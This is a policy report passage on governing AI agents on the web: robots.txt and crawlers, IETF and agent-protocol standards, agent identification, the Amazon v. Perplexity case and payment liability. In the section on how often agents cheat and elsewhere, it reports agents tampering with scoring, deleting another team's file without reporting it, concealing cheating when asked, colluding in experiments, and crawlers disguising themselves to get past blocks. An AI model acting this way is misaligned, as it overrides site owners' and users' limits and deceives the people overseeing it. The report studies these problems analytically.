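Website owners have no such gatekeeper to call on against crawlers, the programs that automatically visit and copy web pages. In 1994 the software engineer Martijn Koster proposed that sites put a text file, robots.txt, at a standard address, asking particular crawlers to stay out of particular pages. A newspaper that wants to appear in search results but not in OpenAI's training data can use the file to ask OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, to stay away from the whole site.

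The IETF published the robots.txt format as RFC 9309 in 2022. It specifies that the file's rules "are not a form of access authorization". If a crawler ignores the file, the site will send it the page anyway, unless the owner has installed something else to block it.

Search engines had reasons to comply, and for decades they mostly did. Websites wanted visitors from search, but they might block a search engine with a bad reputation. A crawler that gathers text to train a model sends few visitors back, so it has less to lose by not complying.

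Recent measurements of compliance with robots.txt don't agree very well, partly because they count different things. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim and colleagues studied 130 bots that identified themselves in their own institution's web logs. Over 40 days they changed the file and watched how the bots reacted. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter requests, and AI search crawlers rarely looked at the file at all. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2025), by Liu and colleagues, found that most AI crawlers belonging to large companies respected the file, but most crawlers that fetch pages for AI assistants did not.

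TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for access, reported that the share of AI bot requests that ignored robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.3% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit benefits from publishers' alarm, and its customers' sites are not typical of the web. These figures probably leave out crawlers that pretend to be people.

In August 2025 Cloudflare, which sells protection against bots, tested whether the AI search service Perplexity obeys websites that ask bots to stay out. It set up new sites that no search engine had listed, asked all bots not to visit, and then questioned Perplexity about them. Perplexity answered in detail. Cloudflare said that when it blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, another visitor arrived that looked like an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity said Cloudflare had attributed another company's traffic to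 it, and argued that fetching a page to answer a user's question is not crawling.

Google tells website owners that its tools for fetching pages at a user's request generally ignore robots.txt, and OpenAI's documentation has said since December 2025 that the file's rules may not apply to such visits. A person who opens a web page doesn't consult robots.txt, so it makes some sense to treat that person's assistant the same way. But a shopping agent that compares prices at forty shops looks a lot like a crawler to those shops.

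Courts in different places have given robots.txt different legal effects. In the United States, the publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had broken the law against bypassing technical protections for copyrighted work. A federal judge in New York dismissed that claim in December 2025, comparing the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. The ruling did not affect Ziff Davis's ordinary copyright claims.

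European law gives machine-readable notices more weight. Under the 2019 Copyright Directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for data mining unless the owner has reserved that right in an appropriate way, such as through a machine-readable notice. The wording of the notice can decide the case. In 2024 an Amsterdam court found that Dutch publishers had not validly reserved their rights against a news-monitoring service, because their robots.txt files named only certain AI crawlers.

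Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, promise to use crawlers that read and follow RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. But signing is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which requires model providers to have a copyright policy. The European Commission has been able to fine providers under the Act since August 2026. A request that Koster proposed on a mailing list therefore now has some public backing. However, the promise concerns crawling to develop models, so it probably does not cover an agent that opens a page to buy something.

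### Why the AI preferences group could not agree

Robots.txt controls where a crawler goes but not what happens to the text afterwards. A newspaper may be willing to let a company copy an article for its search engine but not train a model on it. The IETF formed the AI Preferences group, or AIPREF, in 2025 to write signals that could express such preferences. One of its two main drafts defines the vocabulary, and the other explains how to attach the terms to content, in robots.txt or in the headers sent with a web page. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) explains that the group does not try to enforce the preferences or check whether AI systems respect them. AIPREF also leaves the authentication of crawlers to another IETF group, Web Bot Auth.

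A last call in the group failed to produce consensus, according to IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), an AI-written account of a meeting in March 2026. Much of the difficulty was over the word "search". Publishers wanted to allow search and refuse AI, but the IETF (2026) minutes of the same meeting record a growing recognition that essentially all search now uses AI. Hardly any search engine could honour a definition that excluded AI, but under one that included it, publishers might be agreeing to the summaries that keep readers from visiting their sites. Some participants also feared that sites refusing AI training would disappear from search results, leaving publishers little real choice.

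Another disputed term, "ai-output", concerned the use of content in a model's answers. A proposal from a meeting in Zurich looked promising at first but failed on closer examination. There were also worries about assistive technology, because a blind reader may use an AI tool to describe a page, and few publishers would want to forbid that by accident.

The chairs removed the contentious terms and aimed for what they called a minimum viable product. They encouraged people to describe preferences by purpose, or by how the content would appear, rather than by whether AI was involved. The group planned three days of meetings in Toronto in April to finish the remaining terms and consider new proposals. In October Flanagan still described the standard as a work in progress.

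The group's co-chair, Mark Nottingham, told the March meeting that the group was writing "just a preferences framework", not a legal one. That distinction may be hard to maintain, because the EU's code also commits its signatories to follow later versions of the robots.txt standard if the IETF shows that they are practical. AIPREF's definitions could therefore affect what a company may legally copy in Europe, which gives publishers and AI companies a reason to fight over them.

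Rough consensus also works less well when one side can do without an agreement. When two equipment makers cannot agree on a data format, neither can sell products that work with the other's, so both have a reason to compromise. But crawlers go on collecting text as before if AIPREF cannot agree, so the companies that run them have less reason to compromise.

### What MCP and A2A specify

The main agent protocols began inside companies. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems, and Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in 2025 to let agents work with one another.

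Suppose an airline wants to let agents book its flights. It can run an MCP server that offers two tools, one for searching and one for booking. The agent's software gets a list of tools from the server, with each tool's name, plain-language description and required inputs. The model reads the descriptions and chooses a tool. The software then sends the request in the required format, and the server returns the result.

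With A2A, the airline would instead run its own agent. The airline would publish an "agent card", a file that lists the agent's skills, its address and how to log in. An AI travel agent could send the airline's agent a task, such as rebooking a passenger after a cancellation. The protocol defines the stages the task can pass through, including one where the airline's agent needs more information. Neither agent needs access to the other's internal workings.

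Both sides need these rules to communicate, so the rules can spread as email did. The protocols provide much less guidance on how agents should behave. The 2025 editions of the MCP specification told developers to get the user's consent before an agent uses a tool, but said that the protocol could not enforce this. An agent card can list skills that the agent doesn't have. Neither protocol has rules on who pays if the agent books the wrong flight, or a procedure for complaints.

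Human confirmation shows the difference between a rule for interoperability, such as the format of an approval message, and a rule that only restrains the agent, such as a requirement to ask the user. Rosenberg and Jennings (2026), in *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols*, want agent protocols to manage the harm from models' mistakes, and they include user confirmation among the matters a protocol has to deal with. A protocol can easily define a message that reports the user's approval. If an agent leaves the message out, an airline's server can reject the booking, but if the agent sends the message without having asked anyone, the booking goes through.

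Google and Anthropic no longer own their protocols alone. In June 2025, Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts shared software projects. Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is under the Linux Foundation, that December. The Agentic AI Foundation's board decides on budgets and new projects, while MCP's maintainers decide what goes into the specification. Several large technology companies jointly set A2A's technical direction.

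This arrangement allows quick changes. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* (2026), the edition of 28 July 2026 made MCP "stateless", meaning a server no longer has to keep a record of earlier requests to process the next one. That suits companies that spread their traffic over many servers. The change also removed a feature that engineers at the IETF were hoping to standardise.

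### The IETF's attempt at an agent protocol

In 2025, Cullen Jennings of Cisco and Jonathan Rosenberg of Five9, a maker of call-centre software, began to promote IETF work on agents. They argued that agents from one organisation would have to deal with agents and tools from another, and that a standards body would bring in more points of view than a single vendor could. One of their informal meetings drew 125 people in Montreal and about as many online, according to IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026). An ambitious charter text that Raggett (2026) circulated in January included a full protocol between agents, with A2A as the likely starting point.

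By June the plan was narrower. *Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026) proposed a protocol for long-lived sessions between agents, or between agents and tools, and a framework to describe how existing internet standards fit together. Supporters gave the example of a user who is booking a trip and decides to cancel the hotel but keep the flight. Ordinary web requests were not designed for an instruction like this, which has to reach only some of the companies involved, possibly in the middle of a voice call.

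The decisive meeting on whether to form a working group took place in Vienna on 23 July 2026. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) give the results of the shows of hands.

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Should a group form with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
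| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Most participants wanted a group, but not with the proposed scope. Someone may hold both views if they think a charter is good enough to start with and expect to rewrite it. None of these counts was binding, but under rough consensus the chairs can use them to see which objections the group still has to answer.

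The last row may matter most for a voluntary standard. More than three times as many people offered to write or review documents as offered to build anything. A standard without implementations has no force, because anyone can ignore it without losing a connection.

Several objections at the meeting raised doubts about whether anyone would adopt the IETF's work. Santosh Pallagatti pointed out that MCP and A2A already handled sessions and context at scale, and asked why their communities would rebuild on an IETF layer. Parisa Foroughi noted that A2A already has an identifier for agents working towards the same goal. Stephen Farrell wondered whether the world would pay attention, and suggested waiting until others had shown that agents could pass authorisation to one another safely. The chairs acknowledged that they could coordinate with MCP and A2A but not direct them. A participant from MCP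 had proposed a change to the charter, which was some sign of cooperation.

Others suggested a narrower scope for the group. Ted Hardie thought it should define how context moves between parties that don't fully trust one another, which would make it clearer that the IETF was not trying to replace anyone's protocol. Brian Trammell wanted the smallest set of building blocks that would deal with what was new about agents.

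After the meeting, the charter went back to a mailing list for revision. In October another IETF group named AGENTPROTO among those it would coordinate with, and the IETF listed it as related work for a November session on auditing. These mentions suggest the proposal was still under consideration, but they don't establish that the steering group had approved a charter. By then the IETF had approved a more modest group, Discovery of Agents With Names (DAWN). It will specify how software finds out which agents an organisation offers, such as all the agents in a shop, and how to reach them. The IETF's *WG Action* notice sets December 2027 as the target for submitting the protocol to the steering group.

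These projects repeatedly left out rules that would restrain agents. The Vienna charter excluded the security of agents' behaviour, and one participant objected. Another asked whether the framework would identify an agent's owner for legal liability. Naveed Ihsanullah argued that an audit trail is worth building only if someone can tell who was responsible for the agent, and that the credentials an agent uses while running do not identify a lasting owner. IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) excludes identity management and the evaluation of trust from DAWN's initial scope.

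This is partly good engineering, since small groups with clear tasks tend to finish them. It also suits the IETF, because engineers can settle how an agent announces its address by testing whether two programs connect, but they have no such test for what an agent ought to refuse to do.

### Making restraint a condition of entry

Email is a more hopeful example. For years a spammer could put almost any address in the "from" line, and the standards for checking whether a message came from the domain in that address were optional. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use them. Google defined bulk senders as those sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts. Those who didn't comply risked having their mail rejected. Google later reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users had fallen by 65%.

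The technical standards had been available for about a decade. Two large companies made them effective by refusing to connect with senders who didn't use them, much as the browser makers had done with certificates. Online shops could similarly reject any agent without a signed mandate. But most of the agent orders that Forter saw in late November 2026 went through stores' ordinary pages, so a shop would first have to recognise that a customer is an agent.

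## Can an AI agent be identified, penalised and shut out

Google could require bulk senders to authenticate their mail because it could reject unauthenticated messages. An online shop can't turn away every visitor without a signature, because most of them are people. If the shop does identify a badly behaved agent, it must be able to recognise it when it returns. Shutting the agent out must also hurt someone who can change how it behaves. Exclusion hurts diamond dealers and card merchants because they have lasting names and money to lose, but software owns nothing and can return under a new name within seconds.

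### What a new name costs

Milgrom, North and Weingast assumed that traders keep their names. The calculation below is this report's own extension of their model and drops that assumption.

In the earlier example, a cheat who refused to pay the judge's award lost future trade worth 8.1 times the profit on one honest deal. Suppose he can return under a new name at a cost of K, and other traders trust anyone without a record. Refusing to pay now costs him K or 8.1, whichever is smaller, and he will never pay an award larger than that. The condition for honest trade becomes

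min[K, (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ)] ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)]

Cheating earned an extra 0.5 in that example, so K has to be at least 0.5. If K is only 0.2, a trader can cheat, ignore the award, buy a new name and still come out 0.3 ahead. He can then do the same in the next trade. How much he values future trade makes no difference, because he never loses it.

Undetected cheating makes the problem worse, as it did with the grocer's short weight. If victims notice only one in ten instances of cheating, a dishonest trader needs a new name only once for every ten times he cheats, so K has to be ten times larger.

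| Share of cheats caught | Smallest K that keeps traders honest |
|---|---|
| All | 0.5 |
| One in two | 1 |
| One in ten | 5 |
| One in fifty | None |

The last row has no answer because K would have to be 25, and a trader would rather leave the market, and lose 8.1, than pay that. With these numbers, expensive names stop helping once victims catch fewer than about one cheat in sixteen.

A medieval trader made his deals one at a time, but an agent provider can place thousands of orders under one name before the first complaint arrives. To deter a provider from cheating on 10,000 orders and then abandoning the name, the cost of a new name, K, has to be at least 5,000 times what the provider earns on an honest order. If an honest order earns $1, a new name has to cost at least $5,000. A web domain costs about $10 a year.

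### Making newcomers pay their dues

Changing names helps a cheat less if traders distrust newcomers. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) models a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players meet at random and can change names freely. Cooperation can survive if established players take advantage of newcomers for a while and the newcomers accept it, which the paper calls paying dues. A cheat who changes his name is treated as a newcomer again.

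Dues can replace K in the model above. If a newcomer earns nothing on his first trade, a returning cheat gives up 0.81, which is enough to deter him when victims catch every cheat. If they catch one in ten, he has to make ten trades without profit.

The drawback is that honest newcomers face the same penalty. Friedman and Resnick showed that no other arrangement does much better while names are free, so they also considered changing how people get names. An entry fee deters cheats but keeps out people who can't afford it. Alternatively, a trusted body could issue each person one pseudonym per marketplace, using cryptography that stops even the issuer from linking it to the person.

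In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Steven Adler and colleagues proposed that an issuer give each person one credential, which the person could use to show a website that they were human without revealing who they were. A shop could then limit how many accounts or agents each person used. People might still get around the limit by borrowing or buying other people's credentials.

Online shops could restrict new agents until they earn trust, for instance by capping the value of an unknown agent's first orders, and this would need no new technology. The restrictions would hardly affect Meta, but they would make it harder for a start-up with an honest agent and no record to compete.

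### Signing a web request

Browsers and crawlers traditionally identify themselves with a user-agent string, a line of text that names the program, but anyone can write anything in it. Sites also keep lists of the network addresses that known crawlers use, but these lists are awkward to maintain and are little help with the many agents that run on their users' own computers.

The IETF formed the Web Bot Auth group in October 2025 to replace such methods with cryptographic signatures. Cloudflare promoted a design for this.

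1. The agent provider creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one at a standard address on its own web domain.
2. The agent uses the private key to sign each request it sends. The signature covers the name of the site it is visiting and expires after a short time, so a thief who copies it can't use it elsewhere or for long.
3. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature.
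4. If the signature is valid, the site knows which domain the agent belongs to and can decide whether to admit it.

Signatures prevent impersonation, because a fraudster can't sign as OpenAI without OpenAI's private key. But the fraudster can still register a new domain and sign as that domain. Valid signatures show the shop that two visits came from the same key holder, but not whether that key holder is honest.

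The group's charter leaves most of the remaining work to others. It excludes tracking or assigning reputations, so the group will not produce an equivalent of the judge's list. It also excludes authenticating the user behind an agent and defining terms for what a bot intends to do. The charter covers only sites meant for people, so it does not apply to agents that deal with a shop through an interface built for software.

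The most important exclusion here is techniques for telling bots that don't participate from ordinary visitors. An agent has a reason to sign its requests if it expects to be let in, but if it expects to be refused, it does better to leave them unsigned and look like a person. Signatures therefore make it easy to shut out agents that are willing to be recognised, which are probably not the ones a shop worries about most.

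A shop can improve this by offering signed agents benefits such as faster pages or access to stock data. The charter mentions different levels of service as one reason for signatures. Under the charter, the group should also consider the effect on the web's openness and avoid bottlenecks, because a web that admits only approved software would give a lot of power to whoever approves it.

### Directories, passports and registers

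Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, adds a list of approved agents to the same kind of signature. The merchant looks up the agent's public key in Visa's directory. The signature can show whether the agent is browsing or paying, and the agent can send information that helps the merchant recognise a returning customer. A provider therefore needs Visa's approval as well as a domain name, which raises K. Visa could shut out an agent at every participating merchant at once by removing its key.

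This is close to the power that card networks have over merchants, but it doesn't cover every purchase an agent can make. An agent that uses a shop's ordinary pages and pays with the card stored in the user's account needs neither the directory nor its own token. The network may be unable to tell that purchase from one the user made by hand.

"Know your agent" schemes check who is behind an AI agent. The identity-checking company Trulioo and the payments firm PayOS proposed one in 2025. In their scheme, a checker verifies the developer, records the version of the agent's code and the user's permission, and issues a "digital agent passport". These checks are useful only if the checker tracks people as well as names. Mastercard's list of terminated merchants includes their owners for this reason, and a list of barred agents would need to include owners too.

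It isn't obvious what an ID should be attached to, because a single model can power thousands of agents and an agent can switch models. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggested identifying each instance of a system, such as the copy handling a particular user's task, and attaching information about its history. That would help a shop trace a bad order to the instance that placed it. To predict whether the next order will be bad, the shop would also need to know how other instances of the same model have behaved, since they share its faults.

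In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the economist Andrew Koh consider what institutions agents would need. A company has to register before it can do business, which gives anyone who wants to sue it a name and an address. Registering agents in a similar way could connect each one to a person or company responsible for it. They also raise the possibility of holding agents themselves accountable, which would require agents to have their own assets.

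In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) set out a much more detailed scheme. They argue that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose an independent register in which every AI system is a legal object attached to an identified legal person. Software would check the agent's authority each time it acted, and the responsible person could revoke that authority. They want organisations to admit only registered agents.

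A public register would raise K more than any private directory, because a barred provider would have to form a new legal entity, not just create a new key. But forming a company is cheap in many countries, so the register would also have to record owners. Like Web Bot Auth, the register would work only on agents that a shop can recognise as agents. A law could make it an offence to run an unregistered agent, but someone would still have to find the offenders.

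### Who feels the penalty

When a shop bars an AI agent, any loss falls on the provider or the user, not on the software. The session ends, and the next one starts with no record of the refusal unless the provider has stored it.

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a collection of agents with little autonomy may form a society of their operators but not of the agents. Trading algorithms on a stock exchange compete under strict rules, but they carry out strategies that firms designed, so the society is one of firms. A shopping agent that asks its user to approve each purchase is more like a trading algorithm than a medieval merchant, so a rule-maker who wants to change its behaviour should start with the people who run it.

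The provider is usually the better target for penalties because it can retrain the model, add checks or switch models. A large provider also has a reputation it can't easily replace. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleged that the company had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Whatever the outcome, a company with assets and a reputation has to answer such a claim.

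Other agents have nobody comparable behind them. A hobbyist can download an open-weight model, whose files are public, and run a shopping agent at home. The model's developer may never know, so penalising the developer would come too late to influence the agent and might also be unfair.

The user has a real name, a card, a delivery address and perhaps years of orders in one account. These make it hard to start again under a new identity, so closing the account would be an effective threat. But the user often can't tell how the agent behaves at the shop, and closing the account loses the shop a customer. Users may also want the agent to break a rule, for instance by entering a site whose operator has asked agents to stay out. Such a user has no reason to complain to the agent's provider, which loses nothing until someone else penalises it.

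### Fines and reputations in experiments

A warning about fines might change what the software does even if it can't suffer. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people responding to threats, and they can calculate that a fine would prevent them from reaching a goal. Researchers have tested this in simple games.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents play a donation game. In each round, one agent decided how much of its stock to give to another, which received twice that amount. The giver could see how the recipient had treated others, so generosity could earn a good reputation. After each set of rounds, the most successful agents survived, and new ones learned from their strategies. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew more generous over the generations, while groups running on GPT-4o did not.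 When givers could also punish recipients by spending some of their own stock to reduce the recipient's, the Claude groups did even better, but groups running on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not benefit.

*Institutional AI* (2026), by Marcantonio Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, tests rules with and without penalties more directly. Its agents managed competing firms and decided how much to produce. If they all limited production, prices and profits rose, as in a cartel. With no rules, the agents colluded severely in half the runs. Instructing them not to collude made no reliable difference. When a separate system watched for signs of collusion and applied penalties from a published list, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs.

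That is good evidence that enforcement can do something written rules alone can't, at least for the models in the study. But enforcement was much easier there than in a real market, because the system that imposed penalties monitored every decision, and the agents couldn't leave and return under new names.

Better reasoning doesn't necessarily make agents more cooperative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had models play a game in which each could contribute to a common fund that benefited everyone. Agents could join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. Some ordinary language models kept contributions high, but reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 often contributed little while benefiting from what others gave.

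Most of these models were out of date by late 2026, so their rankings no longer matter much. The variation between them still matters, because a shop that threatens an unknown agent can't predict how it will respond. An agent that behaves well because its instructions mention a fine may also stop doing so when the provider changes the instructions. A penalty that costs the provider money would give it a reason to keep those instructions.

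### How often agents cheat

By December 2026, some tests measured how often agents break rules without special provocation. The safety company Gray Swan had begun publishing test results for each model, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a measure of reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that appears to complete a task without doing it properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

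| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The highest rate among the 20 models was nearly eighty times the lowest. The table shows that low rates are possible, which strengthens the case for holding providers to account, since providers choose the model. The tasks did not involve shopping, so the rates don't predict the share of purchases that will go wrong.

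The three Google models also show that a provider's name is a poor guide on its own, because a shop that trusted or distrusted all "Google agents" would be badly wrong about some of them. The shop would need to know which model an agent was running, but Web Bot Auth signatures identify the operator rather than the model. A provider could also declare the model, but the shop would have to trust that declaration.

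Tests like these could partly replace reputation. A medieval merchant learned about a cheat from the cheat's victims, whereas a shop can check a test result before an agent has harmed anyone. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train models on them. A directory could set a maximum score for entry and test each new version, but it would have to find out when a provider had changed the model.

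Testing matters more because agents don't reliably admit misconduct. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The research organisation METR has also collected cases from outside such tests. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, and 25 of them involved both overreach and deception.

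We can't estimate how common incidents are from a collection of known ones, and hidden incidents are the least likely to be included. But concealment raises K, the amount a new name has to cost. If agents hide half of the cheating that victims would otherwise have noticed, K has to double. A provider can bring K back down by keeping complete logs and letting someone inspect them.

### Amazon and Perplexity

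The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity tested whether a shop needs a court to keep an agent out. In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. The Assistant can work inside the user's Amazon account.

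Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive both before and after the release that Perplexity's AI products could not enter its store. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Perplexity chose not to send a user-agent string that would have revealed the Assistant. Amazon still identified and blocked the Assistant at first, but the companies disagree about whether Perplexity then knowingly changed the string to get back in.

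According to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, Amazon's formal letter of complaint left access open to Comet if it stopped presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser, identified its agents and followed Amazon's conditions. Perplexity had reason to hesitate, because a truthful label would also have let Amazon block the Assistant whenever it liked. Amazon was developing its own shopping agents, and Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports Perplexity's view that the lawsuit was an attempt to suppress a competitor that threatened Amazon's advertising.

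Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian statute. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems until the case was decided, and to destroy the data they had collected. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which an appeals court held a company liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook, with users' consent, after Facebook told it to stop. Further court orders suspended her ruling before it took effect.

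The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw the order out on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*. The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission, and Smith (2026), who wrote the opinion, reasoned that this means a person or a company. The Assistant is a tool, so the court had to decide who was using it to access Amazon. The browser on the user's computer requests each page from Amazon. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send instructions, but on the evidence before the court they never contact Amazon's servers. It is therefore the user who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

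The court was also cautious because the same words apply in criminal cases, where courts resolve real ambiguity against liability. Amazon's reading might have made customers criminals just for asking a browser to shop for them. The judges were not impressed by Amazon's evidence of harm either. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method. Smith thought this harm too abstract and doubted how far customers would blame the Assistant, since they had chosen to use it.

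The ruling is narrow. Smith wrote that it did not create a new legal regime for AI agents, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, such as for a civil wrong. The ruling also depends on how Comet works. Some agents run a browser on the provider's own servers, as OpenAI's Operator did in 2025, so the provider's computers contact the shop directly. A court could well treat such agents differently, in which case a provider's legal position would depend partly on where it runs the software.

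Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision weakens website owners' ability to set terms for agents and that those owners are best placed to guard against the harm (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the case went on in the lower court. Later that month Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal because the August ruling rested on which computers contacted which.

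By then Amazon had also blocked Meta's agent Muse from its store without needing a judge's permission. The August ruling only prevents Amazon, on those facts, from using the hacking laws against an agent that gets in. It does not oblige shops to admit agents, so a shop can exclude one without going to court as long as it can detect it. Amazon wanted a court order for the harder case, where the agent looks like a customer's browser and the shop has to keep paying engineers to find it. The lower court had accepted that Amazon spent many hours of staff time on this work.

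This supports the view that private rules need the state, though less strongly than the history of the trade fairs does. A court order would have been useful because Perplexity is a known company that could have obeyed it. An order would do little against an anonymous agent, because Amazon wouldn't know whom to name in it.

Amazon can also set rules for agents through contracts. It told its sellers that any AI agents they use must identify themselves, follow its agent policy and stop when asked. Sellers who ignore this can lose their business, so Amazon has strong leverage over them. Smith noted that Amazon could still regulate shoppers' access through its terms of service for users. In practice, this might mean suspending customers who send Comet to shop for them. This would penalise people who did not design the agent and may not know how it identifies itself, and Amazon would lose their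 orders.

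## Who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions

An agent can identify itself honestly, get into a shop and pay with a valid card, and still buy the wrong thing. Suppose a woman asks her agent for a model 200 water filter for her refrigerator, at under $40. The agent buys a model 220 for $80, and it doesn't fit. The shop described the 220 accurately and delivered it on time, and her bank paid the amount the agent submitted. She gave the agent access to her money, but she never agreed to this purchase. FBT Gibbons, an American law firm, uses the example of a wrong filter at double the price to illustrate a gap in consumer protection.

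Many shops would take the filter back, and she would lose only the postage. The case is harder if the shop refuses, perhaps because the sale was final. Who bears the $80 cost then depends partly on how the agent paid.

### By credit card

Regulation Z, which carries out the federal Truth in Lending Act, covers American credit cards. Under it, the woman could try to argue that the purchase was unauthorised, meaning that someone used her card without actual, implied or apparent authority and she got no benefit from it. She gave actual authority to buy a model 200 for less than $40. Implied authority covers whatever naturally goes with that task, such as paying sales tax. Apparent authority is the authority the shop could reasonably believe the agent had because of something she did. This is probably her biggest problem, because the shop received an order with a working card and had no way to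 know about the $40 limit.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1026.12*, makes her position worse. Under it, a cardholder who lets a family member or co-worker use the card is liable if that person exceeds the authority given, until the cardholder tells the issuer that the person may no longer use it. If she had sent her teenage son for a $40 filter and he had come home with an $80 one, she would owe the bank $80. By contrast, a cardholder owes nothing when someone without authority orders goods online with only the card's number and expiry date.

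She might instead claim a billing error, which includes goods that she did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* includes late delivery, the wrong quantity and goods different from those agreed on as examples. But the shop delivered the model 220 filter that the agent had agreed to buy for $80. She could refuse the parcel, but the commentary's example of a refusal concerns goods that don't comply with the contract, and this filter complies. Her right to raise claims she has against the shop with the bank doesn't help either, because the shop has done nothing wrong.

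She may get her money back anyway. She can send the bank a billing error notice without contacting the shop first, and the bank may credit her account without investigating. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, warns that customers who dislike what an agent chose have a reason to claim a failure of delivery or acceptance. If the bank accepts her claim and sends a chargeback, the shop loses the $80 unless it successfully contests the chargeback, so it may end up paying even though it has the best legal case.

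### By debit card

Regulation E, which covers debit cards, has a narrower test. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. The test does not include apparent authority, which could help the woman because she never gave the agent actual authority to spend $80. But the *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation E* has almost the same rule about family members and co-workers, and makes the consumer "fully liable" when they exceed the authority the consumer gave them.

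Regulation E also lets consumers dispute an incorrect transfer, but her bank sent the right amount to the right shop. She has no statutory right to dispute the goods themselves, so she would have to rely on the card network's chargeback process. The money has already left her account, whereas a credit card customer can withhold a disputed amount until the bank finishes investigating.

Businesses have even less protection than consumers. American state law lets a bank and a business customer agree on a security procedure for payment orders such as wire transfers. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound by the order, even if it was unauthorised. If a company's agent wires $80,000 to the wrong supplier, the bank may owe the company nothing.

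### Is the agent a "person"?

Both commentaries concern a "person" who exceeds the cardholder's authority, and both regulations define a person as a human being or an organisation. Software is neither, so a bank or a court has to decide who counts as having made the purchase.

The agent might count as the woman's tool, which is how the appeals court treated Perplexity's Assistant when it asked who was accessing Amazon. If so, she made the payment herself and it can't be unauthorised. The purchase might instead count as the act of the agent provider, the organisation that runs the software. The rule about family members would then apply to the provider, and she would still be liable to the bank.

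Her best argument is that the rule should not extend to agent providers. A cardholder can choose which relative to trust and can ask him afterwards why he did something, but she can't supervise a company's model. If a court accepted this, the debit card purchase could be unauthorised, because nobody had actual authority to spend $80. With a credit card she would still have to deal with apparent authority, which Regulation Z leaves mostly to state law.

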